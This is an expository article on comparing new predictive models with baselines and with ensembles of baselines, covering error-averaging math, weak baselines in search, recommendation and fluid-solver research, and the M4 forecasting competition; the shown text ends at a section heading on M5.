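# Benchmarking new predictive models against ensembles of baselines

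## How a combination of methods can beat the best single method

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as next month's sales, the number of patients a hospital will admit next week, or the right answer to an exam question. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of cases with known answers and an agreed scoring method. They usually compare a new model with some number K of existing methods, called baselines, show that it has the lowest error, and conclude that it advances the state of the art. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, quotes a complaint by Sculley and colleagues about a "research and publication culture that emphasizes wins", where a win typically means beating earlier methods on some benchmark.

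A new model that beats every baseline individually can still lose to an ensemble of them. An ensemble, which forecasters call a combination, merges the predictions of several methods into one, for example by taking their mean. Ensembles often have a lower error than any of their members, and anyone who can run the baselines can build one.

These comparisons mean little unless the training, validation and test data are kept separate. Developers fit a model on training data, use validation data to pick settings or choose between models, and keep the test data for the final score. Leakage happens when a model gets information during the test that it would not have in real use, which makes its score too good. Using the test answers to set an ensemble's weights is also leakage.

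Most of the arithmetic below uses mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and truth. Lower is better. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so a miss of 4 counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1.

### The error of an average

Suppose N models predict the same quantity, and write each prediction as the truth plus an error e. Assume that every model is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many cases, and that all models have the same error variance s², which for an unbiased model equals its mean squared error. Assume also that the errors of any two models have correlation r. If r = 1, the two models always make the same error, and if r = 0, their errors have no linear relationship.

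The simple average gives each model the weight 1/N, so its error is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Squaring that sum produces N terms of the kind e₁², each with an expected value of s², and N(N − 1) cross terms of the kind e₁e₂, each with an expected value of r·s². Dividing everything by N² gives

error of the average = s²/N + r·s²·(N − 1)/N = s² · (r + (1 − r)/N)

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use the same derivation to explain why forests of decision trees work, starting with two models, for which the formula simplifies to s²(1 + r)/2. As more models are added, the term (1 − r)/N shrinks toward zero, but the term r stays the same. Ten baselines with uncorrelated errors would cut the error to 0.10 of what each has alone. With r = 0.5, ten baselines cut it to 0.55, and a thousand cut it only to about 0.50.

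Averaging therefore reduces the part of the error that the models do not share. The formula does not include bias, and averaging does not remove bias that all the models share. If every model guesses 3 too high, the average is also 3 too high.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found a way to say this without assuming anything about bias, equal variances or correlation. Take a single case with truth y, members' predictions v, and their mean V. Each member's miss splits into two pieces, v − y = (v − V) + (V − y). Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term drops out, because the members' distances from their own mean add up to zero, and what remains is

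(V − y)² = average of (v − y)² − average of (v − V)²

An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their predictions from the ensemble's. Krogh and Vedelsby called this last term the ambiguity, and the equation is now called the ambiguity decomposition.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 12 and 9. Their squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. An ensemble that averages the two predictions gives 10.5. Its squared error equals the models' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction. Each model is 1.5 away, so the ensemble's squared error is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, a quarter of the better model's. If the models instead predict 12 and 11, their squared errors are still 4 and 1, but both predictions are too high. The ensemble then predicts 11.5, each model is only 0.5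 away, and the ensemble's squared error is 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25, nine times as large as before.

Since a squared distance cannot be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. It can still be larger than that of the best member, as the second case shows. The ambiguity does not depend on the true values, so one can measure how much a set of baselines disagrees on unlabelled cases.

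Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that writers often wrongly cite this equation as the reason all ensembles work, when it holds only for squared error with a plain arithmetic mean. They prove similar decompositions for several other error measures, each with its own way of combining predictions. For right-or-wrong scoring, no decomposition of this form exists, and whether disagreement helps depends on the true answers. They also warn against treating disagreement as a goal. A member that guesses at random disagrees with all the others, but it raises the average error by more than it raises the ambiguity.

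### A new model that beats both baselines and loses to their average

Suppose baselines A and B are unbiased, each has a mean squared error of 1.0, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The formula gives their simple average a mean squared error of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The decomposition gives the same result. The difference between A's and B's predictions has variance 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. Each prediction is half that difference from the average, so the mean squared distance from the average is 1.6/4 = 0.4, and the ensemble's error is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

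Now a new model arrives with an error of 0.8. It is 20% better than either baseline, which is the sort of margin that gets a paper accepted, and it is 33% worse than the average of the two. Both statements are true of the same three models on the same test. (Many papers report the square root of the mean squared error instead. On that scale the new model is about 11% better than each baseline and 15% worse than their average. The percentages shrink and the order stays.)

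The average of A and B beats the new model for any r below 0.6, so the example does not depend on an unusually low correlation. With ten equally good baselines, the average beats the new model for any r below about 0.78. A 20% gain over ten baselines of similar strength therefore shows that the new model also beats their mean only if the baselines' errors are very strongly correlated, and papers seldom report error correlations. A separate question is whether adding the new model to the average would lower the average's error. Forecasters can test this directly, and epidemiologists have approached it by removing ensemble members one at a time.

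### When averaging fails

The example made A and B equally good. When they are not, a simple average can do worse than the better model. Suppose the two models have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, so the simple average has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 2)/4 = 1.75. This is lower than the models' mean error variance of 2.5, but 75% higher than the better model's. Even if the errors were uncorrelated, the average would have an error variance of 1.25. With uncorrelated errors, a simple average of two unbiased models beats the better one only if the weaker model's error variance is less than three times the better model's, and any positive correlation lowers that limit.

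Unequal weights recover some of the accuracy lost by simple averaging. In this example, the best weight for the weaker model depends on r. At r = 0.5 it is zero. At r = 0.2 it is one seventh, and the weighted average has an error of 0.91, compared with 1.45 for the simple average. Krogh and Vedelsby noted more generally that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that it should get no weight.

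A model's weight in an ensemble depends on what it adds to the other models as well as on its own accuracy. In *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2023) combined seven language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, choosing the weights on validation data. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The best single model had a test perplexity of 52.38, compared with 47.31 for the ensemble. A neural network with a perplexity of 58.43 received a weight of zero because it added nothing to the other networks in the pool. A model that counts five-word sequences received a weight of 0.01, even though its perplexity of 141.46 was by far the worst in the pool. That small weight probably accounts for little of the gain. Herel and Mikolov therefore propose that researchers publish their models'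 predicted probabilities on the validation and test sets, so that anyone can add a new model to an ensemble and check whether it helps.

Averaging also gains little when the errors are nearly the same. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models with downloadable weights 529 estimation questions, of the kind one can answer only to within a power of ten. Two answers from the same model to the same question had an error correlation of about 0.91. With r that high, thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones under the formula. Averaging thirty answers cut a model's typical absolute error, measured in powers of ten, by a median of 1.7%.

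Mixing different models did a little better than combining copies of one model, because answers from different models correlated at only 0.59. A mix of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one. No mixture improved on the most accurate model in the pool. Part of the reason is bias, which the formula leaves out. In the main experiment, all 15 models erred too high on average, so pooling them did not remove the shared bias.

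Voting has the same two problems as averaging. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attributed the vote's failure to these shared errors and concluded that consensus does not provide reliability. That seems too strong for what they tested. The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and a plain vote counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's, so unequal strength may explain some of the shortfall. A vote among the top four models, which all scored above 85%, would have been a better test. The vote of all 15 also beat every model outside those four.

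The evidence is mixed on whether combining language models helps less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree when both are wrong, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. This suggests that the gain from combining should shrink as a field's baselines improve. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, found the opposite within a pool of 15 models. Teams beat their best member more reliably when the members were strong, and also when they were close to each other in strength. They tentatively explain that a strong model repeats its own mistakes more consistently, so asking it many times helps less and asking another model helps more.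 The arithmetic above predicts the benefit of closeness in strength, but the benefit of strength itself may not carry over to other pools.

### Which rival the new model faced

"Better than the baselines" can refer to several different comparisons, some harder to win than others. Here, a user is someone who must commit to a prediction before the answer is known.

| Rival | What settles the choice | Could a user deploy it? |
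|---|---|---|
| A baseline chosen in advance | Reputation, earlier benchmarks or validation data | Yes |
| The baseline that looks best on the test | The test answers | Not knowingly: its name comes out too late |
| The per-task oracle, which takes the best baseline on each task | The test answers, task by task | No |
| A simple average of the baselines | Nothing beyond the list of members | Yes |
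| A learned ensemble, with fitted weights or a fitted merging rule | Validation data | Yes, if the validation data resemble the cases to come |

"The best single baseline" in a paper may mean either of the first two rows. The gap between them is partly skill and partly luck. Suppose ten baselines all have a true error of 1.0, and the test is small enough that each measured error varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variations are independent, the lowest of the ten errors will average about 0.92, but the baseline that got it should score about 1.0 on the next test. Picking the baseline after the test therefore gives it a slight unfair advantage through leakage, so a new model that beats it has passed the stricter version of the single-baseline comparison. The new model gets the same kind of advantage when researchers try many versions and report the one that scored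 best on the test.

Till and colleagues compared each team of language models with two baselines. The "hard" baseline was the member that scored best on the test. The "standard" baseline was the median member, which represents the choice of a user who does not know in advance which model suits the task. Each member got as many sampled answers as the whole team and took a vote among them, so the team had no advantage from sampling more. Across 586 teams of strong, well-matched models, the team's accuracy was 1.3% higher than the hard baseline's and 3.7% higher than the standard baseline's. Nearly two thirds of the gain over the standard baseline therefore disappears if the user could have known which member was best.

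The per-task oracle is much harder to beat than either. Researchers who study algorithm selection call it the virtual best solver, and *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) treats it as an upper limit for any real selector. A task can be a whole dataset or a single question. The oracle is very strong on single questions because it needs only one baseline to be right on each. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an oracle accuracy of 97.0% on 200 hard questions, compared with 85.0% for the best of 15 models, picked after the fact.

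Those twelve points are hard to gain in practice. Chen also built real selectors, which read the question and choose a model to answer it, and tested them on an easier mix of questions. The oracle scored 96.7% on that mix. A simple learned selector scored 90.6% on questions it had not seen, against 90.1% for the best single model. Stronger selectors did no better, and one of them, a language model, sent every question to the same model. Chen's interpretation is that the text of a question holds little information about which model will be right when good models disagree. Losing to a per-task oracle therefore does not show that a new model is poor, but readers can easily make that comparison without noticing when a table marks the best baseline separately on every dataset.

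The oracle's performance is an upper limit only for rules that pick one of the members' predictions, as a selector or a vote does. An average can do better. In the example above, with predictions of 12 and 9 and a true value of 10, the oracle picks 9 and has a squared error of 1, while the average is 10.5 and has a squared error of 0.25.

A simple average needs no fitting, so its weights can't overfit, but bad members drag it down. One simple remedy is to use validation data to drop them first. *Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (2024) proposes a learned ensemble and compares it with competitors including the single model with the best validation score, an ensemble of 50 models picked at random, ensembles of the 5 or 50 models with the best validation scores, and several other learned ensembles. A user could run any of these. A learned ensemble can find better weights than a simple average uses,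 but it has to estimate error sizes and correlations from validation data. With few cases or many members, those estimates can be poor enough to make it less accurate than the simple average.

A results table can also list an ensemble as if it were a single model. A random forest, which Breiman introduced in *Random Forests* (2001), usually takes up one row, but it averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees or takes their vote. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the training data and can consider only a few randomly chosen input variables at each split. This restriction is meant to lower r. The textbook chapter on the method, also called *Random Forests*, starts from the same variance formula and reports that the correlation between such trees is typically 0.05 or less. In its example of sorting spam from ordinary email, an ensemble of trees grown on resampled data alone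 misclassified 5.4% of messages, and restricting the variables as well reduced the error to 4.88%.

The distinction between a single model and an ensemble is also unclear for neural networks. Developers often train the same network several times, or tune copies of it differently, and average the results, which makes an ensemble after training. Herel and Mikolov remark that even one large network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is an ensemble of sorts. These practices are legitimate, but it matters which models in a comparison are averaged. If ten runs of a new model have an error correlation of 0.6 with each other, averaging them cuts the error to 0.64 of a single run's, while a baseline that ran once gets no such reduction.

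## Document search: gains over weak baselines that did not add up

Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, has unusually good records of how well its methods work. Since the early 1990s, an annual evaluation called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has released test collections, each with documents, queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Participating groups submit runs, which are ranked lists of documents for every query, and TREC publishes the scores. Researchers reuse the collections for years, so anyone can check whether methods from 2008 rank documents better than methods from 1998.

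The usual score in this literature is average precision, and higher is better. For each relevant document a system returns for a query, precision is the fraction of documents from the top of the list down to that one that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of these fractions over all the relevant documents, counting zero for any that the system missed. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Researchers report the mean over all queries.

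The standard baseline is BM25, a formula from the 1990s. It scores a document by how often the query's words appear in it, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for the document's length. A common improvement is query expansion, in which the system searches once, adds characteristic words from the top results to the query, and searches again. RM3 is a widely used version.

### A decade of gains and no trend

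For *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC collections between 1998 and 2008. They surveyed 108 papers, according to their shorter workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the scores showed no upward trend over the years. The baselines were often worse than the median run originally submitted to TREC, and only a handful of the new methods beat the best automatic run, meaning one produced without human help on the queries.

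The two findings are consistent because each paper chose the baseline from which it measured its gain. A paper that starts at 0.18 and reaches 0.21 can report a 17% improvement even if, years earlier, other systems had reached 0.25. In the survey, a paper's final score depended more on its baseline than on its year of publication. Readers had trouble noticing this because the 108 papers used 83 variants made by cutting and merging 11 base collections, and scores on different variants are not comparable.

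Good baselines were easy to get. Armstrong and colleagues ran Terrier, a free search system, on one TREC collection and got 0.248, better than all but four of the results published on that collection since Terrier's release in 2005. The comparison somewhat favors Terrier, which used the longer version of each query while some of the papers used only the title. Armstrong and colleagues also considered whether the best TREC run was too harsh a standard, since it was in effect the best single baseline picked after seeing the test results, and its score was partly luck. They answered that later researchers had the benefit of hindsight, which the original entrants lacked. Luck in the best run's score also doesn't justify using a baseline that scored below the median.

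Others later overstated the survey's findings by citing it as proof that search had not improved at all. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, pointed out that the survey's plots mixed short and long queries, so many results from short queries fell below a best run that had used long ones. When they kept only the short queries, papers beat the best TREC score more than once across the collections, and on two collections most papers did, though the weak baselines remained.

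### Why gains overlap

Many techniques improve a system by fixing the same failures. Suppose a plain system scores 0.20. Query expansion raises it to 0.23 by finding relevant documents that use different words from the query. A new technique that matches synonyms also raises the plain system to 0.23, so two papers can each truthfully report a 15% gain over the plain system. Using both techniques could give 0.26 if they help with different queries, but the score stays at 0.23 if they help with the same ones.

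Retrieval researchers call a technique's gain additive if it remains when they add the technique to a system that already has other improvements. Overlap between improvements limits additivity, much as correlation between models' errors limits the gain from averaging them.

Armstrong and colleagues tested common techniques by switching them on and off in one search engine. Kharazmi and colleagues report that the gains were additive on average, but that the size of each gain depended on which other techniques were on. Kharazmi and colleagues then tested newer techniques on a much wider range of systems. They divided 71 runs submitted to TREC into 19 weak, 42 medium and 10 strong ones based on score, and applied nine diversification methods, which reorder results to cover more of a query's possible meanings.

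One of these methods used TREC's official list of each query's subtopics, which no real user would have. It significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak runs and 25 of the 42 medium runs, but only 1 of the 10 strong runs. Another, which used only the retrieved documents, improved 8 of the weak runs and none of the strong ones, and made 2 of the strong ones significantly worse. The strong runs still had room for improvement. Kharazmi and colleagues computed the best possible reordering of each run, which was on average 24% better than the diversified runs, for strong runs as well as weak ones.

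### Neural ranking on a tuned baseline

In the 2018 essay on weak baselines, Lin applied the same criticism to neural networks that rank documents. Lin took two recent papers, without naming them, and tuned BM25 with RM3 on the same splits of Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 judged queries. The first paper's best neural model had an average precision of 0.2971, compared with 0.2865 for its strongest baseline. Lin's tuned baseline scored 0.2973. The second paper had compared its model only with two versions of BM25 and reported 0.272 against 0.250 for the better one. Lin's tuned baseline scored 0.2991, and even plain BM25 reached 0.2528 after tuning. Robust04 was a side result in the second paper, whose main experiments used another collection.

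Lin blamed differences between implementations, since several programs described as BM25 give different rankings, but mostly blamed a lack of effort on tuning. Researchers have little reason to tune a baseline when doing so shrinks their reported gain.

Two hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is, as Lin acknowledged. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which Lin co-wrote, therefore collected 109 papers from 2005 onwards with usable average precision scores on Robust04. In 36 of them, the baseline scored below 0.258, the median of the original TREC runs. In 65, even the best result was below that of RM3 with its default settings. Only 6 papers reported a higher score than the best TREC run of 2004. Some of the 109 papers had other goals, such as speed, so a low score was not always a failure.

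The highest score in the whole set, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper by Cormack and colleagues on reciprocal rank fusion, an ensemble method that merges ranked lists by giving each document credit for its position in every list. Researchers had spent a decade reporting gains over single systems while the best known result on the collection came from a paper on combining them.

Yang and colleagues then tested additivity directly. They took five neural models from MatchZoo, a public toolkit, and mixed each one's score for a document with the tuned baseline's score:

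mixed score = α · neural score + (1 − α) · baseline score

They chose α on validation queries, so this is a learned ensemble of two members. The experiment tests whether the neural model adds anything beyond the other member. They ran it on both sets of splits that the two papers in Lin's essay had used.

| System | Average precision, first set of splits | Average precision, second set of splits |
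|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline (BM25 + RM3) | 0.2987 | 0.3033 |
| with DSSM | 0.2993 | 0.3026 |
| with CDSSM | 0.2988 | 0.2995 |
| with KNRM | 0.3033 | 0.3036 |
| with DUET | 0.3021 | 0.3051 |
| with DRMM | 0.3126 | 0.3152 |

Only the gain from DRMM was statistically significant. In its original paper, DRMM improved on BM25 by 0.024, from 0.255 to 0.279. Over the tuned baseline, its gain was 0.012 to 0.014, depending on the splits. So roughly half of the original gain repeated what tuning and query expansion already did, although the experiments differ in more than the baseline.

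The other four models may have small real gains that 249 queries are too few to detect. Yang and colleagues also note that they tested one toolkit's implementations, and that a few hundred judged queries may be too little data to train models that match meanings instead of words. The second caveat proved very important. A year after the first essay, Lin withdrew its scepticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for the December 2019 issue of the same newsletter. By then researchers had begun to rank documents with language models pretrained on large amounts of text, which need far fewer judged queries.

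Neural models now clearly lead on most search benchmarks. *CoverageBench* (2026) reports this on seven datasets, using nDCG@20, which scores the top twenty results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. BM25 averages 0.431 and the neural retriever Qwen3-8B averages 0.650. The benchmark also shows that additivity is as much of a problem as before. It includes rerankers, slower models that reorder the first system's results. One reranker added 0.110 to BM25's average but only 0.026 to Qwen3-8B's. A second added 0.087 to BM25's average but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.018. A paper that tested the second reranker only on BM25 would report a 20% gain, even though the reranker makes the better system worse.

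BM25 remains hard to beat in some specialist collections. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) covers 1,656 queries about *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that biologists study in the laboratory. It reports mean reciprocal rank, the average over queries of a score that is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. BM25 scored 0.593. One small reranker made the ranking worse, while the largest raised the score by 11.4 percentage points. Merging BM25's results with a neural retriever's gave a lower score than BM25 alone.

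That last result shows that an ensemble is not always the stronger rival. But *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025), which publishes reproducible baseline results for a benchmark of hard queries, found that merging BM25 with a general-purpose neural retriever of similar strength consistently beat either one alone.

Old test collections can also be unfair to new methods. Assessors judge only some of the documents, and the standard scoring treats the rest as irrelevant. *Rank1* (2025) reports that almost a fifth of its reranker's top ten results on a 2019 TREC collection had no judgement. After the developers judged these documents themselves, along with those marked as errors, the reranker's score rose from 66.0 to 80.1, while an older reranker's went from 77.2 to 76.9. The developers were grading their own model's results, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But a method that finds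 relevant documents its predecessors missed can score worse than they do, and this may explain part of the flat trend that Armstrong and colleagues saw.

### Film ratings and fluid equations

Weak baselines also occur outside search. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied models that predict how a person will rate a film. They used MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million ratings, and measured root mean squared error. Papers from 2013 to 2018 had reported steadily lower errors on this benchmark, from 0.7815 down to 0.7634. One baseline in those papers was Bayesian matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. Its reported error was 0.8197.

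When Rendle and colleagues set up the same method carefully, its error was 0.7633, which ties with the best newer method and beats all the others. They then added information that competitors in the Netflix Prize, a film-rating contest that ended in 2009, already knew was useful, such as the date of each rating and which films a user had rated. The error fell to 0.7485. Part of this gain is questionable, because the model could see which films a user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings. Rendle and colleagues say that removing this information made the results slightly worse. The version with an error of 0.7633 did not use it.

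The papers that Rendle and colleagues criticized had followed good practice. They used a public dataset and a fixed protocol, searched over settings, and reported standard deviations. One reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the badly run baseline, less than a hundredth of the error that better setup removed. A significance test measures how much a result varies within one setup, so it can't show that the setup is bad. Rendle and colleagues accept that the newer methods might also improve with more care, so their result shows that the published ranking was unreliable, not that the old method is better.

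They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, where any improvement, including to an old method, moved a team up the leaderboard. During the contest, the error of plain matrix factorization on the public leaderboard data fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985, about as much as the leading entry improved in a year. The winning entry was an ensemble that combined the work of several teams, each with dozens of models.

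McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found a larger problem in research on the differential equations that describe fluids. Neural networks that solve these equations approximately are promoted for their speed. Of 82 articles that compared a neural solver's speed with that of a standard numerical method, 76 claimed the neural solver was faster. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

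Many of these articles compared a fast, rough neural solver with a slow, precise standard one. Standard solvers can also run orders of magnitude faster at lower precision, so such a comparison doesn't show that the neural solver is faster at the same accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also require the baseline to be an efficient method for the equation being solved, which many baselines were not.

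They re-ran ten of the results with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method beat the neural solver. One claimed speed-up of up to 1,000 times fell to 7 times, and another claim of the same size became a tenfold slowdown. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple equations, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the field. The 79% depends on two researchers' judgement of what counts as efficient. They also found that articles with fair baselines tended to claim smaller gains.

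Unfavourable comparisons mostly went unreported. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 articles on a type of neural solver that specialists know to be slower than standard methods, and only 7 of the articles compared the two for efficiency. Critics of neural time-series models have similarly complained that the statistical baselines were under-tuned and included no ensemble.

### When a simple baseline is the right choice

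A win over a hand-picked baseline still has some value as evidence. If researchers add one component to plain BM25, change nothing else, and see better results on held-out queries, then the component caused the improvement over plain BM25. The experiment does not show that the component would improve a better system, that the resulting system is good, or how that system compares with an ensemble of existing ones.

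Some researchers defend simple baselines because the interacting parts of a complex system can hide the effect of one change, and because the best systems may belong to companies that do not share them. Kharazmi and colleagues cite a tutorial by Metzler and Kurland that recommends a baseline built on the same principles and in the same framework as the new technique, so that the comparison tests the hypothesis and little else. The tutorial also says that the baseline should be strong.

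A weak baseline can show that a component caused a gain, but so can a strong one, because isolating the component only requires running the same system with and without it. Yang and colleagues did this for each neural model on top of a tuned baseline, and learned more than they would have by testing on plain BM25.

The defence also fails if readers take the result to predict how a technique will perform in a better system. Kharazmi and colleagues tested whether trying a technique on many weak baselines would make such predictions reliable. This helped only when the technique significantly improved at least three quarters of several dozen weak systems, and even then it predicted only that the technique was unlikely to harm a strong system. The evidence is limited to nine diversification techniques and one other, but it is consistent. A simple baseline is therefore reasonable for a first experiment,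 but a paper that claims an advance needs a second experiment on a strong system. Lin would also accept papers that admit their model falls short of the best results and offer insight instead.

### Publishing predictions for every test item

Most readers can't run that second experiment because they would need a working copy of each earlier model. Herel and Mikolov's proposal that authors publish their models' predicted probabilities would remove this obstacle for language models. For the Penn Treebank, authors would publish about 156,000 numbers per model, one for each word of the validation and test texts.

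With those numbers, an ensemble's probability for a word is just the weighted sum

p = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

where each weight λ is at least zero and the weights add up to one. To evaluate a new model, the user fits the weights on the validation text once without it and once with it, and compares the two test scores.

Herel and Mikolov's own work shows why this would help. They had to retrain every model in their ensembles, and on WikiText-103, their largest dataset, they could include only models whose developers had published the training settings. The ensemble on that dataset reached a perplexity of 13.29, against 14.54 for the best single model. One member with a perplexity of 21.14 got twice the weight of another with 18.86, even though the second would rank higher in an ordinary results table.

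However, a model's weight is not its marginal contribution. If two models are nearly identical, one may get all the weight and the other none, even though they would do equally well alone. Comparing scores with and without a model avoids this mistake, as long as the user says which other models were in the pool.

Item-level results are useful even without an ensemble. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines upgrades to the search component of question-answering systems and finds that a higher average can hide queries that the old version handled well and the new one gets wrong.

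Document search researchers have been able to reuse stored system outputs for decades. TREC keeps the ranked lists that groups submit, so Kharazmi and colleagues could apply new techniques to 71 systems they had never run. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database where researchers could also upload later runs, but Lin reports that neither it nor several similar efforts gained traction. The tabular benchmark TabArena has since made stored predictions a routine part of its comparisons.

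Publishing test predictions also makes leakage easier, since anyone who has the test answers can fit an ensemble's weights to them. Lin suggested a leaderboard that runs researchers' code on test data they have never seen. But Lin expected little to change until conferences stopped accepting papers that beat only weak baselines, because a researcher who adopts a stricter standard alone publishes less.

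## The M forecasting competitions: averages as the benchmark to beat

Papers on document search mostly compared new methods with single systems and rarely with combinations of systems. Forecasters have studied combinations since the 1960s, and in 2018 their best-known competition used an average of three methods as its official benchmark.

In 1969, Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set according to its past errors. The combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either original set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits Bates and Granger, and Reid, who published at about the same time, with the first general method for combining forecasts optimally.

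### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have mean squared errors a and b. Let c be the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation multiplied by the square roots of a and b. A combination that gives the second forecast a weight of w and the first a weight of 1 − w has an error of

(1 − w)²·a + w²·b + 2w(1 − w)·c

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at

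w* = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

and the error there is (ab − c²) / (a + b − 2c). The denominator, a + b − 2c, is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts.

With the best weights, a combination of two forecasts is never worse than the better one, but the weaker forecast's weight can be negative. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens when the correlation between the errors is higher than the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. For example, if the error variances are 1 and 4 and the correlation is 0.8, the best weight for the weaker forecast is −1/3, and the combined error variance is 0.8. The two forecasts mostly make the same errors, and the weaker one makes them larger, so giving it a negative weight cancels part of the better forecast's error.

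### M4 and the Comb benchmark

The M competitions, named after their founder Spyros Makridakis, are public contests in which teams forecast many time series whose later values the organizers hold back. The first appeared in 1982. The fourth, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series from areas such as economics, finance, demographics and industry, chosen at random from a database of 900,000. Of the 100,000 series, 95,000 were yearly, quarterly or monthly, and the rest were weekly, daily or hourly. Teams forecast the next 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly one and 18 of each monthly one. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 50 of the 248 participants submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series.

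The organizers used two error measures. sMAPE divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the true value, so a forecast of 110 when the truth is 100 has an error of 10/105, or 9.5%. MASE divides a forecast's average error by the average error that a rule repeating the value from one season earlier would have made over the series' history. The official ranking used an average of the two, called OWA.

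The benchmark, called Comb, was the simple average of three methods. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, describe them:

- Simple exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past values, with smaller weights for older values, and uses it as the forecast for every future period.
- Holt's method also estimates a trend and continues it in a straight line.
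- Damped exponential smoothing also estimates a trend but flattens it over time, because Holt's method tends to forecast too high, especially far ahead.

Comb averages decades-old methods without fitted weights, yet only 17 entries beat it. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organizers' summary of the results, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The table shows the margins over Comb that Agathangelou and colleagues list for four of the leading entries.

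| Place | Entry | Lower sMAPE than Comb | Lower OWA than Comb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl: exponential smoothing mixed with a neural network | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| 2 | Montero-Manso and colleagues: seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with learned weights | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and colleagues: a weighted combination of statistical methods | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov: the median of four statistical methods | 5.3% | 5.6% |

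Six teams entered pure machine-learning methods. None beat Comb, and only one beat Naïve 2, which adjusts for the season and then repeats the last value. Machine-learning methods had also done poorly in an earlier comparison on M3 data. Many series were short, and the shortest yearly ones had 13 observations, which gives a flexible model little data to learn from.

Comb is a fairer benchmark than a single method, but its members all belong to one family and differ mainly in how they treat the trend, so their errors are probably highly correlated. The sixth-placed entry, a plain median of four methods, is a stronger simple benchmark. Like Comb, it has no fitted weights, and its sMAPE was 94.7% of Comb's. The sMAPE of Smyl's winning entry was 90.6% of Comb's, so it was 4.3% better than the median, less than half its margin over Comb.

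Pawlikowski and colleagues, who came third, report in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018) that neither averaging every available model nor combining only the top performers was ever the best option. Adding Naïve 1, which repeats the last value, improved the combination in many cases, even though it was often the worst model by itself. Similarly, Herel and Mikolov's learned ensemble later gave a small weight to a very poor language model.

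Good methods often made similar errors. Agathangelou and colleagues reran the ten best entries on all the series, then plotted their errors on the four series of each frequency with the highest average error across the ten methods. The error lines were mostly identical on the daily, monthly, quarterly and yearly series but differed more on the hourly series. Choosing series this way favors cases where every method fails, so the plots probably overstate how correlated the errors are in general.

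### M5: machine learning wins with averages

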